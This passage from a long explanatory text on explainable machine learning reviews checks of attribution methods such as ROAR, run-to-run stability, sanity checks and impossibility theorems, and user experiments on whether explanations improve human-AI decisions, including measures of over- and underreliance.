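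One weakness of ROAR is that it tests new networks, when the explanation is supposed to describe the original one. Another is that it seems to give blurry heat maps better scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed heat maps with two standard filters. Smoothing can't add information about the network, but the smoothed maps got better ROAR scores in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. A variant of the test called ROAD gave similar results.

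The shape of the removed area probably explains this. Networks retrained on photographs of birds reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when the removed half was a random rectangle. Neither kind of removal depends on the network. Scattered pixels have neighbours that show nearly the same thing, while a rectangle can hide most of a bird.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with strange inputs by adding a condition to the definition of fidelity. Attributions must predict the effects of removing or changing parts of the input, and the model's training must have included changes of that kind. A developer who includes these changes in the original training can avoid retraining later, but someone explaining another company's finished model can't.

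Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can also change them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a test on 116 features inside a language model. SHAP values gave some indication of the size of the effect of adjusting each feature, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28, but almost no indication of its direction.

### Running the explanation again

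LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so the third check is to run them several times on the same case without changing anything. Suppose three runs of LIME give a loan applicant these weights:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Credit history | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Existing debts | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Years at address | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

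Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of $n$ features by the formula $1 - 6\sum d^2 / \bigl(n(n^2-1)\bigr)$, where $d$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Runs 1 and 3 rank the features in the same order, so they score 1. Run 2 swaps credit history and debts, so it scores 0.8 against each of the others. The average over the three pairs is 0.87. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses this average to measure how consistent LIME is on images.

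Income ranks first in every run, but the order of credit history and debts varies by chance, which the average doesn't show. A lender that told the applicant "credit history was the second most important factor" might have named debts instead if it had run the explanation method again.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run each explanation 50 times and find the longest list of top-ranked features whose ranges of values are clearly separate. With a random forest on two of their four datasets, SHAP's list was longer than LIME's in all 50 cases. On heart disease data, it was at least as long in 74% of cases.

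Other recent results on repeated runs are fairly reassuring. In Patel's study, the typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that, across ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images, agreement about the ten most important patches averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Agreement between runs shows only that a method gives the same answer each time. A method that ranked the features alphabetically would score perfectly. LIME would too if it used the same random seed on every run, even though a different seed could still produce a different explanation.

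### Changing the input slightly

For the fourth check, the developer alters the case a little and explains it again. A common measure compares the change in the attributions with the change in the input:

$$\max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Conti and colleagues trace this approach to Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, who argued that similar cases should get similar explanations. Agarwal and colleagues objected that a model may not treat two similar cases alike. They instead proposed measures that divide by the change in the model's output or internal numbers.

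If a model's risk score jumps at a bilirubin level of 5.94 mg/dL, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly between a patient at 5.9 and one at 6.0. An abrupt change in the explanation is therefore suspicious only where the model's behavior is steady.

Patel tested a change that developers often make for convenience, replacing each person's age with the midpoint of a range without changing the random forest. The test used three, five or ten ranges. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the ranges, the class stayed the same while SHAP's value for age changed by more than almost any difference seen between runs.

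SHAP varies so little between runs that even tiny shifts can stand out. With ten ranges, the typical shift was only about 0.001 in probability, and with three ranges of equal width it was about 0.02. The three most important features usually stayed the same throughout, so a user might have noticed the shifts by comparing the sizes of the numbers, but not by reading only the top of the list.

In two of the six settings, the rounding changed LIME's value for age by more than that value ordinarily varies between two runs. In the other four, the change was no larger than this variation, so a user who compared two single runs couldn't have distinguished it from chance.

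### Models whose reasons are already known

The fifth check uses a model that the developer understands completely. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review. Generating artificial data isn't enough, because a model trained on records in which only income affects repayment may still learn to use something else. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, therefore uses handcrafted models, where the right attributions follow from how the researchers built them.

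Tests on such models can expose faults that random sampling doesn't cause. *Regional Explanations* found that LIME, like Shapley values, can credit features from a formula that the model didn't use for the case being explained. It proposes grouping cases for which the same features matter, then measuring each feature's importance within the group.

A method that succeeds on a small handmade model may still fail on a large network. Even someone who knows a model completely can't always tell which attribution is right, as with the values of 0.3 and 0.5 for the loan applicant. The developer has to decide what the numbers should mean before testing whether they are correct.

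### Heat maps from networks that know nothing

A network with random weights is also a model whose reasons are known, because it has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

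In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks memorized the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures.

The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. People find such maps convincing because they expect the bird in a picture of a bird to matter. Another popular method, integrated gradients, was harder to judge because the change in its map was easy to miss. After several layers had become random, the map still showed the shape of the bird, but its split between pixels counting for and against the prediction no longer had any relation to the original.

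*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the test depends on the pictures used. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures made to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Its maps for the trained network differed visibly from its maps for a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a good reason to distrust a method's heat maps of ordinary photographs, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the network in every setting.

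### When methods disagree

Data scientists also compare explanation methods with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where, according to one method, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, while according to another it favoured approval.

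Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, they listed the 11 most important words according to each method. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the words held the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the importance of patches very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

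In a further study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of the choices were based on a method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third on which explanation better matched the person's intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

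Choosing an explanation by intuition can defeat the purpose of explaining a model. Someone who expects asthma to raise the risk of dying from pneumonia would reject an explanation that correctly showed that the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, and would keep one that hid this fault.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

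### Questions that attributions can't answer

Common attribution methods can be useless for determining how a model responds to a small change in one feature, even when the developer calculates them perfectly. For example, they may not show whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), published in PNAS in 2024, proves this limitation.

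The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's share depends only on its own curve.

Two further conditions must hold. First, the feature must have a continuous range of possible values around the case, and the baseline must include some values outside the short range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with a wide choice of functions made of straight-line segments further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

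Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to say whether the score rises or falls with income. Call the lowest chance of a right answer for any model with a falling score the sensitivity, and the lowest chance for any model with a rising score the specificity. Whatever rule the user follows,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

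Suppose a model's only feature is income, and an applicant who earns £50,000 scores 0.6 while the average score is 0.4. Income's share must be 0.2, whether the score is still rising at £50,000 or peaked just before and has begun to fall. Because the share depends on the average over all applicants, it doesn't show how the score changes at incomes close to £50,000.

People do draw this kind of conclusion from Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that treated values close to zero as evidence that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the measured benefit. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow in general.

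To test whether the problem arises in real networks and not only in the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to guessing. These results suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical, although few users would ask about a single pixel.

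The theorem doesn't cover every case. Attributions are reliable for linear models, where a feature has the same effect everywhere. The gradient, which measures the model's slope at the case being explained, correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it may still fail. The theorem is also not an objection to using Shapley values to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction.

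The most dependable alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For models whose output can't change faster than their input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would give an over 90% chance of detecting whether 5% changes in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The same formula gives five runs for a single feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a related proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods whose values never jump can fail to show which way to move a feature when a case is near the decision boundary. The most stable methods may therefore produce bad advice for applicants who only just missed approval. A developer who selects a method by the fourth check alone could make this worse.

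### What passing the checks establishes

A model's owner can deliberately produce harmless-looking post-hoc explanations for a harmful model, so an outside auditor needs access to the model as well as its explanations.

An explanation that passes all five checks describes the model accurately, at least for the cases and changes the developer tried. If the model has learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia, an accurate explanation will include that pattern. The checks can't show whether a doctor who reads the explanation will notice the pattern or make better decisions because of it.

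## Designing a test of whether explanations help people decide

The main argument for giving decision-makers explanations is that a person who sees the model's reasons will notice when they make no sense. She will reject that advice and keep the rest, so she and the model together will do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, say the purpose of local explanations is to help users decide whether to trust a recommendation.

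For an explanation to help a loan officer catch a model's wrong predictions, it has to match what the model does. Wrong predictions also have to come with odd reasons more often than right ones do, and they may not. For example, the model could approve an applicant for sensible reasons, such as her high income and long credit history, a week before she loses her job. The loan officer also has to read the explanation, recognize an odd reason and act on it.

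The officer must also have something to contribute. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, name two possibilities: information that the model lacks, and a different ability to use the same information. In their experiment on house prices, participants saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that a perfectly rational person who had the facts of the case and the model's prediction would gain nothing from an explanation, because it adds no information. If explanations help, they must do so by making the same information easier for real people to use, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

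### The two rates behind a team's accuracy

Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let $a$ be how often people end up right in those cases, and $r$ how often they end up right in the others. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

Here is an invented example with 100 yes/no decisions, where the model is right on 84:

| | People right when the model is right | People right when the model is wrong | Right out of 100 |
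|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 95% of 84 | 50% of 16 | 87.8 |
| With explanations | 97% of 84 | 40% of 16 | 87.9 |

With explanations, people accept 97% of the good advice instead of 95%, but they also accept 60% of the bad advice instead of 50%, so they have become more willing to accept advice of any kind. The totals are almost identical, and a researcher who reported only those would miss the change. If the explanations worked as promised, $r$ would rise and $a$ would stay the same. For example, accepting 95% of the good advice and rejecting 60% of the bad would give a total of 89.4.

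The total also depends on how often the model is right. With the rates in the table, explanations would lower the total by 1.6 points if the model were right on 70% of cases, and raise it by 1.4 points if the model were right on 95%. A researcher's choice of cases for an experiment can therefore unintentionally determine whether explanations seem to help.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate judgment from willingness with two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of correct advice that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong advice they accept, then

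$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

The function $Z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A higher $d'$ means people are better at telling good advice from bad, and a lower $c$ means they accept advice more readily. In the example, $d'$ barely changes, from 1.64 to 1.63, while $c$ falls from −0.82 to −1.07, so people have become more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it.

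Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, and others had various kinds of help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was present, and this shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.

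### Measuring over- and underreliance

The simplest measures of reliance look only at final decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, uses definitions that, for yes/no decisions, amount to

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}}, \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{correct advice rejected}}{\text{all correct advice}}$$

In the example, explanations raise overreliance from 50% to 60% and lower underreliance from 5% to 3%.

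These measures can't distinguish a person who followed bad advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer both before and after showing the advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants choose an option and rate their confidence, then see the AI's response and can change their choice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found similar designs in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

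Suppose the people without explanations in the example had given first answers too. Over 1,000 decisions, the results might be:

| First answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 640 | 640 |
| wrong | right | 200 | 158 |
| right | wrong | 100 | 80 |
| wrong | wrong | 60 | 0 |

People accepted wrong advice 80 times, but in 60 of those cases they had already made the same mistake, so the advice misled them only 20 times. Two other measures use only the middle rows, where the person's first answer differs from the model's. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the model was right, here 158 of 200, or 79%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that they kept when the model was wrong, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

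The table also shows complementary performance. People alone are right 74% of the time, the model 84%, and the two together 87.8%.

A drawback of asking for a first answer is that it makes people think about a case before they see the advice, which a busy loan officer may not do. Johnson instead had participants judge all the cases without the AI's advice, then judge them again with it, in a different order. In pilot studies, people did not notice the repetition, but they may still have improved with practice.

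Guo and colleagues object to all measures that judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because accepting advice with a 90% chance of being right is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They define the right level of reliance as how often a perfectly rational person would choose the model's answer over the human's when the two differ. They then separate the performance lost by choosing the model's answer too often or too rarely from the performance lost by choosing it in the wrong cases.

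In the table, people and the model disagree 300 times. Suppose these disagreements are of two recognizable kinds, 200 in which the model is right 90% of the time and 100 in which it is right 20% of the time. The best policy is to accept the model's answer in the first kind and reject it in the second, which would bring overall accuracy to 90%. The participants chose the model's answer 178 times instead of 200 and reached 87.8%. Someone who also chose it 178 times, but only in the first kind of case, would have reached 88.2%. So 1.8 of the 2.2 percentage points lost come from accepting the model's answer too seldom, and 0.4 from accepting it in the wrong cases.

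By this standard the participants underrely on the model, although the simpler measures gave 50% overreliance and only 5% underreliance. The calculation is more informative, but the researcher must know how reliable the model is in each kind of case. It seems best to report the simpler measures too, since readers can compare them across studies.

### The real task or a stand-in

Explanations are often easier to test on a *proxy task*, a simplified stand-in for the real decision. One example is the simulation test described in the first section, where people guess the model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, suspected that such tests give misleading results because they force people to pay attention to the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it.

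The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments by showing either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

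| Explanation | Preferred it in the proxy task | Preferred it in the real task | Accuracy in the real task, AI right | Accuracy in the real task, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 62% | 37% | 78% | 63% |
| List of ingredients | 38% | 63% | 81% | 48% |

People who did the proxy task preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who did the real task preferred those that listed ingredients. Accuracy on the proxy task was 64% with both kinds, so it didn't show which was better either. In the real task, overall accuracy was similar with both, but people caught far more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. They still trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. A company that chose the explanation its users preferred would therefore have left more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

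Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the real task, a common way to test software. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them attend to the explanations. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that even a test on the real task can mislead if the researcher changes how people do it.

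Misleading explanations can also raise ratings of trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Ratings may still help predict whether people will use a system at all. A researcher who wants them should collect them after the last decision, so that questions about trust don't influence how participants treat the advice.

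### Who takes part

Researchers may never have tested most explanation methods with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human testing, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported testing an explanation method with people.

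The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", a common name for these tests. They cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had involved users. They argue that even if their search had missed nine tenths of the tests, the share would be only 7%.

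Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some tests used only two or three experts. Others merely asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

Doctors and loan officers are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers usually pay members of the public to take part online. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Results from these experiments may not carry over to experts. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts rely less on explanations of single predictions, because they can often decide from the raw data.

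One compromise is to invent a task that anyone can learn. In Johnson's study, participants took a tutorial on the symptoms of a fictional bone disease, then diagnosed it in virtual creatures made of eight blocks. The tutorial gives everyone relevant knowledge, but the task can't reproduce a doctor's years of experience or the pressure of other patients waiting.

### What to compare explanations with

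A good test randomly assigns people to at least four groups:

- no help
- the model's prediction alone
- the prediction with its confidence score
- the prediction with an explanation

In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would attribute the full gain of 28 percentage points to explanations, even though accuracy was already 22 points higher with recommendations alone.

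The third group matters because a confidence score is easy to provide and also tells people which predictions to doubt. An explanation that helps no more than the score does may not be worth the time it takes to read. Some researchers show another group a fake explanation. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Berger and colleagues describe, one group saw the model's prediction with randomly highlighted words. If random highlights help as much as real ones, people aren't using the information in the real ones.

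The researcher should also compare each group with the model alone, which requires no extra participants. Hemmer and colleagues note that researchers often show that people do better with AI than without it, but don't check whether they do better than the AI alone. In the meal test, people given explanations scored 74%, while someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

### Pay, feedback and the number of cases

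Participants with nothing at stake may click through without reading, so researchers often pay a bonus for accuracy. The bonus should reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give an example in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be late. They gain $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and lose $1 for booking a late one. They lose $0.50 for passing up a punctual flight and gain $0.80 for passing up a late one. Under these rules, booking earns more on average only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. If all mistakes cost the same, the limit is 50%. Booking a flight with a 40% chance of delay is a good decision under the 50% limit but a bad one under the 36% limit, so researchers must score people by the rule used to pay them.

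Larger bonuses don't guarantee better judgment. Johnson offered one group £4.50 and described the fictional disease as life-threatening, and offered another group £1.50 and described it as mild. The first group took longer to decide but accepted more of the wrong advice. The experiment had only 52 participants, so the result is tentative.

Telling people after each decision whether they were right teaches them how reliable the model is. Their behaviour then changes during the test, so an average over all the cases mixes decisions made before and after they learned this. Benk and Miller avoided this by giving feedback in the ten training rounds but not in the ten test rounds. Early mistakes by the model can also spoil people's impression of it, so Johnson made sure that the model's first six predictions were correct.

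The number of cases in which the model is wrong usually limits what a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

decisions. For a rise in overreliance from 50% to 60%, that is about 385 decisions on wrong advice. If each person sees 25 cases and the model is wrong on four, each group needs 97 people, and four groups need nearly 400. The true requirement is higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis had about 309 participants on average.

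A researcher can save money by including more of the model's mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did when they made half of Theta's answers wrong. She can then put the measured rates into the formula for team accuracy with the model's real value of $p$. But people who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than real users would be, and the formula can't correct for that. She should also vary the mistakes, because a result based on the same four errors may depend more on those errors than on the explanations.

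### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman and colleagues argue that a researcher can justify calling people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Even a large experiment that pays participants well may not meet this condition.

In another version of their flight example, 500 people use a model that predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and some also see LIME explanations. Those who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But they never told participants how many flights run late. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. A warning of delay is then right 80% of the time if half of all flights run late, but only 31% of the time if one in ten does, in which case ignoring the warning would be right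 more often. Participants who don't know how often flights run late can't tell how much weight to give a warning. The model's confidence score doesn't solve this problem in the example, because it's unclear from the description whether the score takes the prediction itself into account.

Hullman and colleagues examined 39 experiments with AI advice, published between 2018 and 2021, that their standard covered. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from all 39, but only seven experiments gave participants enough information in every group, and three more did so in some groups. In 25 of the experiments, the researchers also judged decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

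One could object that real users rarely have this information either. A loan officer, for example, may not know how often the model is right about similar applicants. Hullman and colleagues answer that real users have their own goals and knowledge, which participants judging imaginary flights lack. Their criticism also doesn't invalidate the comparison between groups. If randomly assigned participants decide more accurately with explanations than without, the explanations caused the improvement, even if nobody knows how well either group should have done.

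## What experiments with users have found

By 2020, several experiments had shown people making more accurate decisions when a model's predictions came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at these experiments again and noticed that in nearly all of them the model alone would have done better still. The meal test in the previous section was one of them, and these are two others:

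| Task | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |

On the hotel reviews, help from the model raised people's accuracy by 23.5 points, but accepting every prediction would have raised it by 35.9. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more advice will improve their scores. So an explanation that merely persuades people looks as useful as one that helps them spot bad advice. The model also gave little bad advice, and people who are right only half the time probably struggle with many of the cases the model gets wrong.

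### People and a model with similar accuracy

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the model was about as accurate as the people. In two tasks, people judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The researchers used pilot tests to measure how accurate people were alone, then chose questions on which the model was about equally accurate.

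| Task | Questions | People alone in the pilot | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| LSAT | 20 | 67% | 65% |

The researchers recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk. Roughly 100 people remained in each group after a screening test, which about two thirds failed on the LSAT task. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, either LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, or one of the researchers picked a convincing phrase by hand. No automatic method gave sensible explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers shortened the explanations in a preparation book and wrote similar arguments for the wrong options.

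People who judged reviews earned five cents for each right answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Someone who accepted all of the model's answers would have scored 84% and missed the bonus.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. Every assisted group on all three tasks achieved complementary performance, meaning that people and the model did better together than either did alone. But no kind of explanation did significantly better than the confidence score. On the beer reviews, there were enough participants, and their scores varied little enough, that a true benefit of more than about one percentage point from LIME's highlights is unlikely.

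The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already showed people where the model was more likely to be wrong. The researchers had adjusted it to match how often the model was right on other reviews. In each review task, the model made one mistake on the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest and seven on the other 25. To add much, an explanation would have had to expose the one high-confidence mistake or help people judge the low-confidence reviews correctly.

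### Gains on right answers, losses on wrong ones

Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, as in the invented example in the previous section.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, people did about 5% better with LIME's highlights than with the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could also learn to discount the model. In a sample of participants' descriptions of what they did, 30% of those judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the model, compared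 with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

A newer experiment, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), may explain the cancelling effects. 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI system, and the researchers counted how often they gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which by itself was associated with fewer of these mistakes. But people who found the system more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to feel more strongly that it was responsible for the result, and both feelings were associated with more mistakes. The researchers assigned explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, so the experiment can't prove that those feelings caused people to follow bad advice.

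Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments against the model's answer. An "adaptive" display highlighted only the evidence for the model's answer when its confidence was high, and the evidence for both answers when its confidence was low. People agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone who suspects that an answer is wrong may still not know the right one. To do better on the high-confidence half, they would also have had to find the single mistake among 25 reviews.

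### Why explanations written by people did no better

Participants in a pilot study complained that LIME's highlights sometimes made no sense. But adaptive explanations produced about the same accuracy whether a person or LIME chose the highlighted phrases, which suggests that the problem was not simply poor highlights. Participants still preferred the explanations with phrases chosen by a person. On the beer reviews, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% for LIME's.

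The human explainers made the best short case for whatever answer the model had given, even when it was wrong. A convincing case for a wrong answer can do more harm than a clumsy one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people judge when to be suspicious, and that making them as convincing as possible may be the wrong aim.

These explanations also had no connection to the model's workings. A phrase that a researcher finds convincing may not have influenced the model's answer. The comparison therefore shows that more plausible explanations didn't help, but not whether more faithful ones would.

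Few participants used the explanations to check the model's reasoning, which is the use researchers hope for. Of the 138 people in the sample of descriptions who mentioned using the explanations, 17 said they had checked the reasoning, and 29 said the explanations had helped them skim the text.

### Readable models in front of users

Post-hoc explanations leave things out, so people might do better when they can see the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model.

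In the first experiment, 1,250 people each saw the same eight facts about every apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some had no model. For the others, the researchers varied only how the model appeared:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model with two features | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Model with eight features | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups on these apartments came from what people could see of the model, not from the quality of its predictions.

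People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so by the simulation test in the first section, this was clearly the most intelligible version. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, though following them more closely would have reduced their errors. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues took from the study, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone.

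The researchers also included apartments whose prices the model predicted badly. Its weights added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Although the weights showed the cause of the error, people who could see them corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

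The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out apartments with an unusual layout, and the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't almost disappeared. The group that saw all eight weights also did worst on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but both experiments gave the same result.

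The third experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds, using a quantity called *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the readable model with two features as for the black box with eight.

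These results are consistent with the case for readable models in the section on building them. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma fault by studying the whole pneumonia model at length, with medical knowledge and already suspecting a problem. In the apartment experiments, people saw the weights while making a series of quick estimates, and they mostly didn't catch the errors. A hospital could reasonably choose a readable model so that its developers can inspect it, without showing the weights to every doctor.

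### Data scientists reading their own tools

Of all users, developers have the best chance of understanding an explanation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used InterpretML's additive model and its graphs. The other five used SHAP with a black-box model of boosted trees that was about as accurate as the additive model.

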